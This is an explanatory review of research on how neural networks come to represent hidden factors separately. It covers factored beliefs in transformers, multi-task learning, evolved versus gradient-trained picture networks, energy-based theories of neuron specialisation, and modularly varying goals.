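Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied this with artificial data whose hidden parts they knew exactly. The data came from five random processes running side by side. At every step, three of them each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. The researchers replaced each combination of five symbols with a single number, which gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, to predict the next token in sequences of these numbers. Nothing in the data marked a token as a combination of five symbols.

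To predict well, the network has to track what the past tokens imply about the hidden state of each process. For a process with three possible states, this takes three probabilities, only two of which can vary freely because they add up to 1. (Two of the five processes are based on quantum physics and have no such list of states, but they also need two free numbers each.) A network could store this information in two ways. A joint code has one number for every combination of states, or 3⁵ = 243 numbers, of which 242 can vary freely. A factored code handles each process separately and needs only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers.

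The trained transformer came close to the factored code. After its last layer, 11 directions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activity. A perfect factored code would need 10 directions to reach 95%. A joint code has 242 dimensions, but most of its variance lies in a minority of them, so it would need 135 directions. The main model was 120 neurons wide, too narrow for the full joint code, but a model 480 neurons wide also learned a factored code.

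Shai and colleagues also tested whether each process has its own directions, which a low count doesn't show. For each of the five processes, they varied its symbols, held the other four processes fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activity moved. The five sets of directions needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared very little. Subspaces that share no dimensions may still not be perpendicular, so the researchers also measured overlap directly. The two main directions for each process were nearly perpendicular to those for the others, but the weaker directions overlapped.

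The separation begins as soon as a token enters the network. A learned table turns each token into its initial activity, and after training this table had about 12 important directions. We would expect this number if each process had its own directions, since distinguishing three symbols takes two dimensions and distinguishing four takes three.

The output layer probably helps. It gives each token a score and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so adding scores multiplies probabilities. When the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, so a network can produce it exactly by adding five separate contributions to the token's score.

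### When separate beliefs lose nothing

A factored code predicts as well as a joint one if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the tokens so far, learning the state of one process gives no further information about the others. Suppose there are two hidden switches, and the tokens imply that the first is on with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. If the switches are conditionally independent, the chance that both are on is 0.72, and we can calculate the other three combinations the same way. Two numbers determine all four probabilities, so storing them separately loses no information. Shai and colleagues proved that the processes remain conditionally independent from one token to the next, provided that each token updates the belief about each process separately.

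In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each process's behaviour depended on the symbol from the one before it. This made their states correlated, but the beliefs about them could still be updated separately because each token determines all five symbols. The trained transformer again used about 10 dimensions.

Noise breaks conditional independence. Suppose two independent switches are each on half the time, and each token reports both settings, but half of the reports are replaced with one of the four possible tokens at random. When the token for "both on" arrives, there is a 62.5% chance that both switches are on and a 75% chance that each one is. A factored code keeps only the two 75% figures, which multiply to 56%. It loses the information that each token is either a correct report of both switches or random.

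Shai and colleagues replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens in this way. At every noise level, the transformer's activity shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 5% noise or less, it stayed near 10. With more noise, the number of dimensions gradually rose as the predictions improved.

They conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factored codes, even when these codes make predictions somewhat less accurate. A simpler explanation may be that gradient descent tends to learn first whatever reduces the error fastest, and here the separate beliefs account for most of what can be predicted. If so, a fully trained model would keep a factored code only where it loses little accuracy by doing so.

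Recurrent networks gave weaker results. One with 32 neurons per layer needed 10 directions to account for 95% of the variance in its activity, and one with 64 needed about 16. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory, spread their activity over more directions even at 32 neurons. All these networks were still much closer to the factored code than to the joint one.

None of the experiments involved a sparse mechanism shift. The five processes followed the same rules throughout training, so each dataset came from a single environment. Ordinary training can therefore separate factors without shifts, at least when the data are this clean. This result is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues that independence alone can't determine the factors, because their theorem concerns unordered snapshots of continuous factors, whereas each process here produces its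 own pattern over time.

### Learning many tasks at once

Training a network on many classification tasks at once can also lead it to separate the factors those tasks depend on. Johnston and Fusi showed in 2023 that networks trained this way tend to represent each factor along its own direction, so a linear readout fitted on some combinations of factors also works on new ones. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, extended this result to noisy inputs that arrive over time and proved conditions under which the separation must occur.

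In their setup, each trial has a hidden point with D coordinates, which might represent an object's colour and position. At each of 20 time steps, a fixed random network scrambles the point with fresh noise added and passes the result to the network being trained. The trained network then has to answer a series of yes-or-no questions about which side of a given line the point is on.

Suppose the network gives the correct probability for each answer. If it gives 84% for "above the line", the best estimate of the point lies one standard error above the line. If it gives 97.7%, the estimate lies two standard errors above. The answers therefore encode distances, and the distances from two lines that aren't parallel are enough to locate a point in a plane. In general,

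μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ( (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(ŷ) + b )

Here μ is the estimated point, ŷ lists the probabilities, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. One standard error after t observations is σ/√t. The rows of C give the directions that the boundaries face, and b gives their offsets. The formula requires at least D tasks whose boundaries face D independent directions.

A typical output layer applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of neurons, and Φ⁻¹ almost exactly undoes that function. The estimate μ is therefore nearly linear in the network's activity. With far more than D tasks, the directions for different factors also become perpendicular. The noise is essential, because without it every correct answer is 0 or 1 and carries no information about distance.

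The experiments agreed with the theorem. With two factors, the researchers fitted a linear readout on three quadrants of the plane and tested it on the fourth. For recurrent networks the median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when they fitted it on all four. With more factors, readouts did badly when there were fewer tasks than factors. Once there were as many tasks as factors, transformers did almost perfectly and their factor directions were close to perpendicular, but recurrent networks needed more tasks. Extra noise during training could make up for a shortage of tasks. Three tasks with more noise worked as well as 12 with less.

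The result also held when the inputs were correlated. This suggests that range independence, where each factor can take its extreme values regardless of the other factors' values, may matter more than statistical independence.

Many of the neurons responded to both factors, so a neuron-level measure such as Eastwood and colleagues' D could rate these networks as entangled, as Vafidis and colleagues point out. Perpendicular directions at the same scale also do not determine which axes are correct, as with the round Gaussian cloud. The lines in these tasks ran in every direction, so nothing in the training marked colour and position as the right axes. The experimenters could find those axes only because they already knew which factors to look for. Tasks that each depend on a few factors could mark the axes, but the theorem for that case relied on a penalty that enforces sparse predictors.

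Another way to fix the axes is to restrict what the neurons can do. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) divides a layer near the end of the network into groups. In each group, the most active neuron outputs 1 and the rest output 0, so the layer can't hold a mixture such as (c + p)/√2. Its theorem covers factors with discrete categories, such as a colour that is red, green or blue. If the groups match the factors in number and size, and the network solves enough different tasks perfectly, then each group holds one factor and each neuron one category.

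With five factors of five categories each, their theorem calls for at least 25 tasks, but 20 were enough in practice. This makes sense because an object that isn't in any of a factor's first four categories must be in the fifth, so only 5 × 4 = 20 quantities are free. Training was unreliable, though. Three of five runs reached perfect performance with 20 tasks, and two of five did with 25. Every run that succeeded also separated the factors. With fewer than 20 tasks, training never reached perfect performance.

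This success depended on a special method that picks one winning neuron in each group. When Gutheil and colleagues let the neurons in a group share the output instead, the factors no longer separated properly. On simple pictures of coloured shapes, they also added a penalty on the connections to the output, because the separation was weaker without it.

### Recovering factors from class labels

In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved that an ordinary classifier trained on a single task can recover the factors up to a linear map if the task has enough classes. (Cross-entropy is the usual measure of error for classifiers.) In their model of the data, the factors form a point z on a sphere, and the members of each class c cluster around a centre v_c. The density of class c is proportional to exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩), where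 κ sets how tight the cluster is and ⟨v_c, z⟩ measures how closely the two directions agree.

If all classes are equally common, the logarithm of the odds between classes c and c′ is κ⟨v_c − v_c′, z⟩. The classifier calculates these odds from its activity f(x) in the layer before the output, using a weight vector w_c for each class and an overall scale β. Perfect predictions require the two to be equal for every pair of classes:

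κ⟨v_c − v_c′, z⟩ = β⟨w_c − w_c′, f(x)⟩

Because both sides are linear, the activity f(x) must be a linear function of the factors z if the class centres differ in enough directions. With d factors, this requires at least d + 1 classes.

The class label acts here as an environment label, because the distribution of the factors shifts from one class to another. These shifts may be dense, so the theorem recovers the factors only up to a linear map. Sparse shifts could in principle make it possible to identify the true axes.

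In simulations with 100 classes, a linear readout explained 99.8% of the variance with five factors and 82.1% with 20. With five factors in very tight clusters, it explained 65.5%. Reizinger and colleagues then trained classifiers on standard benchmark images. In one set of rendered scenes, the correlation between an object's true and predicted size was 0.99 using the network's activity, compared with 0.21 using raw pixels. On real photographs of a robot arm, the correlations for the two position factors were 0.83 and 0.71 using the network's activity, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 using pixels.

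The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. In dSprites, another of the benchmarks, every shape appears at every position, so the shape label carries no information about position. A perfect classifier could discard position, yet the correlation for horizontal position was 0.99. The network may have kept information that the task didn't require, and the correlation was already 0.92 for the raw pixels.

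On ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, linear readouts could predict most human-labelled properties of a picture better than chance. Some properties, such as whether the picture was unusually dark or bright, could also be read from an untrained network. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the labels probably aren't the true factors. All of this is evidence only that the factors can be decoded, which is the weakest sense of disentanglement. In Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks, removing a direction that encoded a factor made almost no difference to performance.

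### A skull drawn by two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce messy representations. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is *fractured* if it holds the same concept several times in disconnected pieces, such as separate procedures for counting bricks and counting apples. It is *entangled* if behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other, such as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the trees in the background.

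Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. A small network draws each picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. One lineage led to a skull. They converted the skull's network into a standard layered network that does exactly the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from random starting weights by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

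Since the only inputs are positions in the picture, we can draw each neuron's activity as a picture too. In the evolved network, these pictures become symmetrical in the early layers, and some correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, they are a patchwork with no symmetry until the output layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight just distorts the picture.

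Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that a skull evolved by AI agents instead of human visitors also changed more smoothly than one trained by gradient descent.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters more than the use of gradient descent. They cite an earlier study in which evolution also produced needlessly large networks when the goal was to copy a particular picture. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a face, and the skull inherited that symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start.

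The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3, released in 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got the same sum wrong three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed with an ape's. These failures may come from fractured concepts, but a model could also fail because its training data included few pictures of ape hands. Kumar and colleagues say that a model could stop making such mistakes and still be fractured inside, so tests of behaviour alone can't refute the hypothesis.

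Studies of the models' internals are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a network trained on the board game Othello, which had learned many narrow rules about particular squares instead of the game's general rules. Other work found that language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb that each apply only within a certain range.

### Could the trained skull be tidy after a rotation?

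One objection is that Kumar and colleagues should have examined subspaces rather than neurons. As in the rotated two-neuron layer, a symmetrical pattern could be spread across neurons that don't look symmetrical individually. Changing a single weight has the same problem, because each weight in a rotated network affects several factors.

Kumar and colleagues reply that the trained network's patterns are too disorderly for a rotation to fix, and that their fine detail looks little like a skull. They also looked at the principal components of each layer (the directions in which its activity varies most) and changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, but the trained one didn't.

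The random changes are the better test because they don't depend on which axes we choose. They make it unlikely that the trained skull is just a rotated copy of the evolved one. But they mainly show that the evolved network is robust, and a network can be robust without having separate parts for the eyes and mouth. Searching for subspaces and then removing them, as Saha and colleagues did, would test for separate parts more directly.

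### Getting tidier networks from gradient descent

Two later studies suggest that gradient descent can do better on these pictures. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of the evolved networks, randomized the remaining weights and retrained the networks. The retrained networks were partly organized, with many symmetrical neurons, but never matched the originals.

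Do and colleagues also started from an ordinary dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that were near-copies of others, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left much clearer patterns. To score the networks, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Removing near-copies gave scores above zero on the skull, butterfly and apple, while three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three, even with the same number of weights. The scores peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell with more or fewer layers.

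This supports the idea that the trained networks are fractured, since so many of their neurons were redundant. It also shows that the outcome depends on the architecture. The score is a rough guide, because any weight that doesn't matter much improves it.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first network's activity, and penalized the first when that activity was hard to compress. (Two of the four researchers also worked on the original hypothesis.) With this penalty, a network trained by gradient descent drew the butterfly using much more regular patterns. A transformer learning division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with remainders, also generalized to new problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps with the penalty.

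Training with this penalty isn't ordinary training, because the penalty is meant to encourage regular representations. The comparison run, however, used only weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Its internal patterns gradually became highly regular over about 79,000 steps, long after it had fitted the training problems. A network may therefore reach low training error well before its representation becomes regular, and one that looks fractured early in training may not stay that way.

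### What the two sides disagree about

Shai and colleagues say their results support the optimism that Kumar and colleagues question. But the two studies differ in several ways, so both could be right.

The biggest difference is in the data. In Shai and colleagues' sequences, each process constantly varies separately from the others, whereas the skull network was trained on a single picture, in which the mouth never opens. Nothing in a single picture would lead a network to develop a separate part for the width of the mouth, and none of the theorems predict that it would. Symmetry is a fairer test because it is visible in the picture, and the trained network failed to use it. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might help, but they think it might also just produce more fracturing with a lower error.

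Architecture also explains some of the gap. Transformers separated factors more cleanly than recurrent networks in experiments by Shai and colleagues and by Vafidis and colleagues, and depth and wiring made a large difference to how networks represented the skull. Nobody in these studies trained a transformer to draw the skull, so we can't say how much of the entanglement comes from the type of network.

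The two sides also mean different things by a good representation. Shai and colleagues ask whether each factor has its own subspace in the network's activity, while Kumar and colleagues ask what happens when someone changes the weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly describes fractured representations in terms of interventions, noting that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still disagree under interventions. Shai and colleagues didn't remove any of the subspaces or alter any weights, so their results show that the factors have separate subspaces but don't yet show how the transformer responds to such changes.

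A network could keep its factors in perfectly separate subspaces and still be fractured, meaning that it has learned the same rule several times over. In the main experiment of Shai and colleagues, the three processes with three symbols all followed the same rules. A unified network might use the same machinery to update its beliefs about all three, while a fractured one would have a separate copy for each. The study measured where the network stores these beliefs, which doesn't establish how it updates them.

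A better test would train networks on many skulls whose features vary. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) already uses suitable pictures, including a skull with an opening mouth and an apple with a removable stem. Each set of pictures comes from changing one weight in an evolved network, so that network has an unfair advantage in any comparison. But the pictures would work well for comparing two ordinary networks, one trained on skulls that differ in one feature at a time and the other on skulls whose features all change together. If sparse changes help ordinary training, the first network's parts should be more separate.

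## The range of the factors and their statistical independence

The network trained on skulls that differ in one feature at a time could be at a disadvantage if every skull is the same baseline skull with one change. Its training pictures would include wide-open mouths and closed eyes, but never both together. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) develops a theory in which such missing combinations determine whether single neurons specialise.

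An earlier version of the theory, *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), dealt with statistically independent factors, but the newer one needs only range independence. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) describes a closely related condition, in which every combination of possible values can occur, though some may be much rarer than if the factors were independent. Range independence is weaker than this condition because only the extreme values have to combine freely. Both conditions allow factors to be correlated, as the ICM principle does.

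### The energy cost of mixing

The network in the theory is a linear autoencoder. It receives the factors, turns them into neural activity by taking weighted sums, and reconstructs them from that activity in the same way. The reconstruction has to be perfect, and no neuron's activity may be negative, since a brain cell can't fire at a negative rate. Among the networks that meet these requirements, the theory picks the one that uses the least energy:

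energy = ⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

Here z is the list of activities, ⟨...⟩ is an average over the data, W_in and W_out are the weights into and out of the neurons, and λ sets the penalty on weights relative to the penalty on activity. Weight decay and the ReLU function, which replaces negative activity with zero, are rough machine learning equivalents of two of these ingredients.

If a factor averages zero, it is negative some of the time, so a neuron that carries it needs a bias, a constant that keeps its activity from falling below zero. Suppose colour (c) and position (p) both average zero and are uncorrelated. We can compare one mixed neuron with two specialised ones that use the same weights:

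mixed: z = w1·c + w2·p + b

specialised: z′ = w1·c + b′ and z″ = w2·p + b″

The bias that uses the least energy is the smallest one that keeps activity non-negative, so b = −min(w1·c + w2·p), b′ = −min(w1·c) and b″ = −min(w2·p). The average squared activity of the mixed neuron is w1²·var(c) + w2²·var(p) + b². For the specialised pair, the total is the same except that b′² + b″² replaces b². Mixing therefore saves energy only if b² < b′² + b″².

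If w1·c and w2·p sometimes reach their minimums in the same picture, then the mixed neuron needs a bias of b = b′ + b″. The square of a sum of positive numbers is larger than the sum of their squares, so the specialised neurons incur a smaller penalty. If the two minimums never coincide, the mixed neuron can use a smaller bias and may incur the smaller penalty.

### Four corners and a cross

Two small datasets show both outcomes. In the first, each picture has one of the four combinations of colour and position (±1, ±1), which form the corners of a square when we plot them. In the second, an experimenter starts from a baseline of (0, 0) and moves one factor at a time, giving (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), which form a cross. In both datasets, the factors average zero and are uncorrelated.

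With weights of 1 and 1, the specialised neurons each need a bias of 1, so b′² + b″² = 2. In the corner dataset, c + p can be as low as −2, so the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, and specialising lowers the sum of squared biases from 4 to 2. In the cross dataset, c + p never falls below −1, so the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1, and specialising would raise the sum from 1 to 2.

One mixed neuron can't hold both factors, so the network also needs one for the difference, c − p. If we divide the weights of both mixed neurons by √2, the weights cost the same in total as those of the specialised pair. The average squared activity, added over both neurons, is then:

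| Dataset | Specialised neurons | Sum and difference neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners | 4 | 6 |
| Cross | 3 | 2 |

The four points of the cross form a square turned by 45 degrees. They are all the combinations of high and low values of c + p and c − p, so the most efficient network has one neuron for each of those two variables instead of one for c and one for p. This is the rotated two-neuron layer with biases added.

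### The general condition

Dorrell and colleagues proved when specialisation is optimal for any finite dataset and any number of factors, provided the network has more neurons than factors. We first subtract each factor's average and choose its sign so that its minimum is at least as close to zero as its maximum. Each neuron of the cheapest network then carries only one factor if, for every set of weights w that mixes two or more factors,

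(min_i w·s^(i))² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k ⟨s_j s_k⟩ > Σ_j (w_j min_i s_j^(i))²

where s^(i) lists the factors of picture i. If any mixture violates the inequality, the cheapest network has some mixed neurons. The first term is the squared bias of a mixed neuron, the second accounts for correlations, and the right-hand side adds up the squared biases of the specialised neurons. The weight penalty λ doesn't appear. For encodings of a given strength, weights cost least when the factors have perpendicular directions, and specialised neurons already satisfy that.

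The condition can also be stated geometrically. Let F be the matrix with each factor's squared minimum on the diagonal and the negative of each covariance elsewhere. Neurons specialise if the set of points satisfying yᵀF⁻¹y = 1, usually an ellipse, lies inside the convex hull of the data (with two factors, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points). In both small datasets this ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square encloses the circle, but the cross's convex hull is a diamond whose sides come within 0.71 of the centre and cut through it.

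Strong correlation does not by itself prevent specialisation. Suppose the four corners occur with unequal frequency, so that colour and position have a correlation of 0.98. The condition for the mixture c − p becomes 4 − 1.96 > 2, which still holds. It holds at any correlation below 1, because all four corners are present.

Specialisation doesn't require the exact corners either. If pictures fill the square evenly and we trim all four corners equally, it remains optimal until the trimmed edges touch the inscribed circle. By then the square has become a regular octagon and lost about 17% of its area.

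These results assume perfect reconstruction, so even the rarest combination matters. Dorrell and colleagues also tried a dataset in which one corner made up 1% of the samples and the other three shared the rest equally. With a heavy penalty on errors, the network reconstructed every corner and its neurons specialised. With a lighter penalty, it used less energy but made some errors, and its neurons became mixed. A combination that rarely occurs in real data may therefore not help neurons specialise.

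### Which sparse shifts keep the corners

The cross comes from about the sparsest experimental design possible, but in this theory it works against representing the factors in separate neurons. This is because the baseline is fixed, so all the other factors stay in the middle of their range whenever one moves.

A sparse mechanism shift need not remove the corners. If one photographic studio uses mostly red objects and another mostly blue ones, and both place them anywhere from left to right, only the mechanism for colour differs. The pooled pictures still include all four corners (red left, red right, blue left and blue right). Pairs of pictures that differ in one factor also keep the corners, provided the pairs start from many different scenes. A network trained on skulls that vary in one feature at a time would have a better chance of disentangling the features if the others varied from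 one comparison to the next. In the other set of skulls, all the features change together, so the corners are missing there too.

When one factor causes another, a shift may be needed to create the missing combinations. A working motor always points the lamp towards the object, so no picture shows the object on the far left and the lamp aimed to the far right. A faulty motor that aims slightly too far to the left changes one mechanism but still doesn't produce that combination. Disconnecting the motor and turning the lamp at random does. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) explain that hard interventions, such as turning the lamp at random, make a factor's range independent of its causes' ranges, and that some soft interventions do the same. They also proved that if the factors' ranges are already independent and the mixing function is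 a suitable polynomial, a specially designed learner can recover the factors without any interventions, apart from their order, scale and starting point.

### Cutting corners in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues first tested the theorem on linear networks. It correctly predicted which datasets would produce mixed neurons, and in one case removing a single data point changed the outcome. A measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not predict the results.

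They then trained nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the simplest task, a 9 × 9 image had one lit pixel. The image was divided into nine regions, and a network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons had to output which region contained the pixel ("where") and its place within that region ("what"). Training penalized both the weights and the neurons' activity.

The researchers scored each network by measuring how much information each neuron carried about each factor when the others were known. This stops a specialised neuron from looking mixed just because its factor is correlated with another. The score is 1 if every neuron carries information about only one factor and 0 if every neuron carries equal information about all of them.

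They changed the training data in three ways:

- **Removing a corner.** Losing one combination of "what" and "where" from a corner made little difference, but losing more produced mixed neurons.
- **Removing the diagonals.** They removed combinations from the middle outwards. Even when the gaps reached all four corners, each corner lost only one combination, and the neurons stayed specialised.
- **Adding correlations.** Duplicating examples along a diagonal made the factors more dependent but kept every combination. It caused less mixing than cutting corners did at the same level of statistical dependence.

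An autoencoder with three factors gave similar results, as did a network trained on 12,288 naturalistic images with six varying factors. However, the second network used a method designed for disentanglement, in which each learned variable can take only ten values.

Removing the non-negativity and energy constraints from the what-where task eliminated specialisation, even though "what" and "where" were independent and every combination was present. The networks still encoded both factors, but each neuron responded to both. Range independence is therefore not enough without something that favours aligning the factors with individual neurons. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) explains that a penalty on squared activity or squared weights is unchanged by a rotation, so it can't favour one set of axes, whereas non-negativity can, because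 rotating a square of non-negative activity pushes some of it below zero, and raising it again takes more energy.

### Rhythms and rewards

In recurrent networks, factors can be signals that change over time. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to produce two waves of different frequencies. When the waves were cos(t) and cos(2t), the neurons mixed them. The second wave is at its maximum whenever the first is at either extreme, so two of the four corners of their joint range are missing. The neurons specialised when the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, in which case the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values. They also specialised at ratios such as 3:2, where enough corners remain, although the proof for that case is incomplete. Nonlinear recurrent networks behaved the same way.

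In another experiment, nonlinear recurrent networks learned to imitate a small network whose activity the researchers controlled. The networks stayed specialised when the researchers added correlations to that activity but kept its corners, where several units take extreme values at once. Specialisation disappeared when they removed the corners, and weakened more slowly when they made the corners less frequent.

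The theory may also explain why two experiments on grid cells, brain cells that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, had conflicting results. In the first, which alternated between randomly placed and fixed rewards, the cells continued to encode only location when the experimenters added rewards. In the second, the cells responded to both location and reward. That experiment kept the possible reward locations fixed for a day at a time, which ruled out some combinations of reward and location.

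Dorrell and colleagues simulated linear recurrent networks that tracked their own position and their displacement from a reward. They varied the share of rooms in which rewards appeared only at two fixed places. The neurons stayed specialised until every room had this restriction. If we treat the rooms as environments, letting the factors vary freely in a minority of them was enough to keep the factors separate.

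Neurons can look more mixed in recordings than they are if researchers don't know all the factors. In a further simulation, a network tracked three objects with correlated positions, using separate neurons for each. When the analysis left out one object, the neurons for that object seemed to respond to a mixture of the other two. *INTENSE* (2026) found a related problem in recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, and attributed about 40% of the apparently mixed responses to correlations among the animals' behaviours.

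### When the network does not receive the factors directly

In the original theorem, the network receives the factors themselves. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theorem to imperfect reconstruction and to networks that receive weighted sums of the factors, which is a step closer to receiving pixels. The condition for specialisation is still exact, but the ellipse now depends on how the factors are mixed and on λ.

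As a result, corners no longer guarantee specialisation. For the four-corner dataset, their formula makes mixing optimal whenever colour and position affect the measurements equally strongly and in directions less than 60 degrees apart. Overlapping directions can also make neurons specialise when missing corners would otherwise have made them mix. In pictures, turning the lamp and repainting the object change many of the same pixels, so such overlap is probably common.

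A nonlinear network can also represent a variable with two neurons, one that responds when the variable is above a certain value and one that responds when it is below. Neuroscientists call this ON–OFF coding, and it occurs in the retina. *Convex Efficient Coding* finds that, for a non-negative variable, this saves energy unless the variable is zero often enough. If the variable is otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single neuron becomes optimal when the variable is zero more than about 43% of the time.

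The case against the cross is weaker if a nonlinear network uses ON–OFF coding, with separate neurons for red, blue, left and right. Suppose the baseline and the four changed pictures are equally common. If we scale the neurons so that the output weights incur the same penalty in each arrangement, and ignore the penalty on the input weights, the average squared activity is 1.6 for ON–OFF coding, 1.8 for the sum and difference neurons, and 2.8 for the two linear specialised neurons. The arrangement with the lowest activity therefore keeps colour and position in separate neurons. The experiments with nonlinear networks removed corners from a fuller range of combinations and did not test a bare cross, so it is still unknown how such a network would behave on one in practice.

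### Larger networks

Large language models don't meet the theory's assumptions exactly. The activity passed between a transformer's layers can be negative, and *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* notes that penalties on activity are less common in machine learning than penalties on weights. The theorem also requires more neurons than factors, but a language model may represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

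Modular structure may not require an explicit penalty on activity. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that it also appeared in ReLU-type networks when the noise in each neuron depended on its activity. But the inputs in the paper's main task were independent and the task had separate parts by design, so the conditions favoured modularity.

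For anyone who wants to edit a network, the larger limitation is that the theory covers neurons but not subspaces. Saha and colleagues note that most transformers have mixed neurons, but in the experiments with five random processes, a transformer still had nearly separate subspaces. In the cross dataset, the lowest-energy linear network mixes colour and position in both neurons, but the two factors have perpendicular directions, so an engineer could still read or remove either one.

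## Whether changing a task one part at a time makes networks modular

Dorrell and colleagues' theory attributes specialisation to the combinations a dataset contains and the energy that neurons use. An older idea from evolutionary biology attributes it to change over time. If the climate and the food supply change at different times, an animal with separate systems for body temperature and digestion can adapt one without disturbing the other. Biologists have tested this idea with modularly varying goals (MVG), in which a task shifts sparsely while its subtasks stay the same.

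### Two goals for one retina

The best-known evidence for MVG comes from Kashtan and Alon, who evolved logic circuits and small neural networks in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). Each neural network took as input a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high, where certain patterns in the left and right halves counted as objects. Some networks always evolved to detect whether there was an object on the left *and* on the right. For others, the goal switched every few generations between "left and right" and "left or right".

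Kashtan and Alon evolved their networks instead of training them by gradient descent. They scored a population of 600 networks, copied the better ones more often, and mutated the copies at random. Under the fixed goal, the evolved networks were not modular. Under the alternating goals, they had one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined the two modules' outputs.

The proposed explanation is that a modular network needs fewer changes at each switch. Suppose the left and right modules output l and r, each 1 if the module finds an object and 0 otherwise. A final neuron that fires when l + r exceeds a threshold computes "and" if the threshold is 1.5 and "or" if it is 0.5, so switching goals requires changing only one number. A tangled network may need many simultaneous changes, which random mutation rarely produces. Kashtan and Alon suggested that, over many switches,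 the population drifts towards a region where networks good at one goal lie close to networks good at the other. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, found the same two effects, modular structure and faster evolution, in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

### A replication that found only tangles

CallumMcDougall introduced the research of an AI Safety Camp team that tried to reproduce the retina result in 2022. The team's networks were not modular under either fixed or alternating goals, across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents.

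The replication used a simpler rule than the original study for choosing which networks reproduce, and it left out the logic circuits. The team argued that such details shouldn't matter if MVG is as general as it is supposed to be. That is reasonable if the aim is to rely on MVG in AI training, but simulated evolution can be sensitive to details. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) found that modular goals produced modular structure when mutations multiplied connection strengths by random numbers, but generally not when they added random numbers, because addition keeps pushing weak connections away from zero while multiplication leaves them weak.

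MVG also failed in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), where simulated gene networks faced alternating targets and did not become more modular at any setting, even when only half the genes mattered to the contest between host and parasite.

The team also had trouble defining a modular change. They proposed that a switch between two goals is modular if there are two networks, one good at each goal, that differ only inside a single module. A reader objected that any switch would meet this definition, and the team agreed. A network often needs only about a tenth of its parameters, so it could change those and leave the idle ones as they were.

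### Why repeating a switch may not help

The team suspected that alternating between the same two goals had selected for non-modular networks specialized for that one switch. For example, a network could compute the answers to "left and right" and "left or right" together, and change only which answer it outputs. It would adapt as quickly as the modular network without having a separate detector for either side.

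If the goal changed to "left but not right", the modular network could still adapt by changing its final part. The network that kept only the two old answers could not adapt this way, because both answers are the same whether a lone object is on the left or the right.

The team therefore proposed drawing goals at random from a large set that share the same subtasks, and never repeating one. The retina task is too simple for this, since there are only 16 ways to turn two yes-or-no answers into one, and ten of them depend on both. They suggested training a network to compute ax + by from images of two handwritten digits, x and y, with values of a and b that keep changing.

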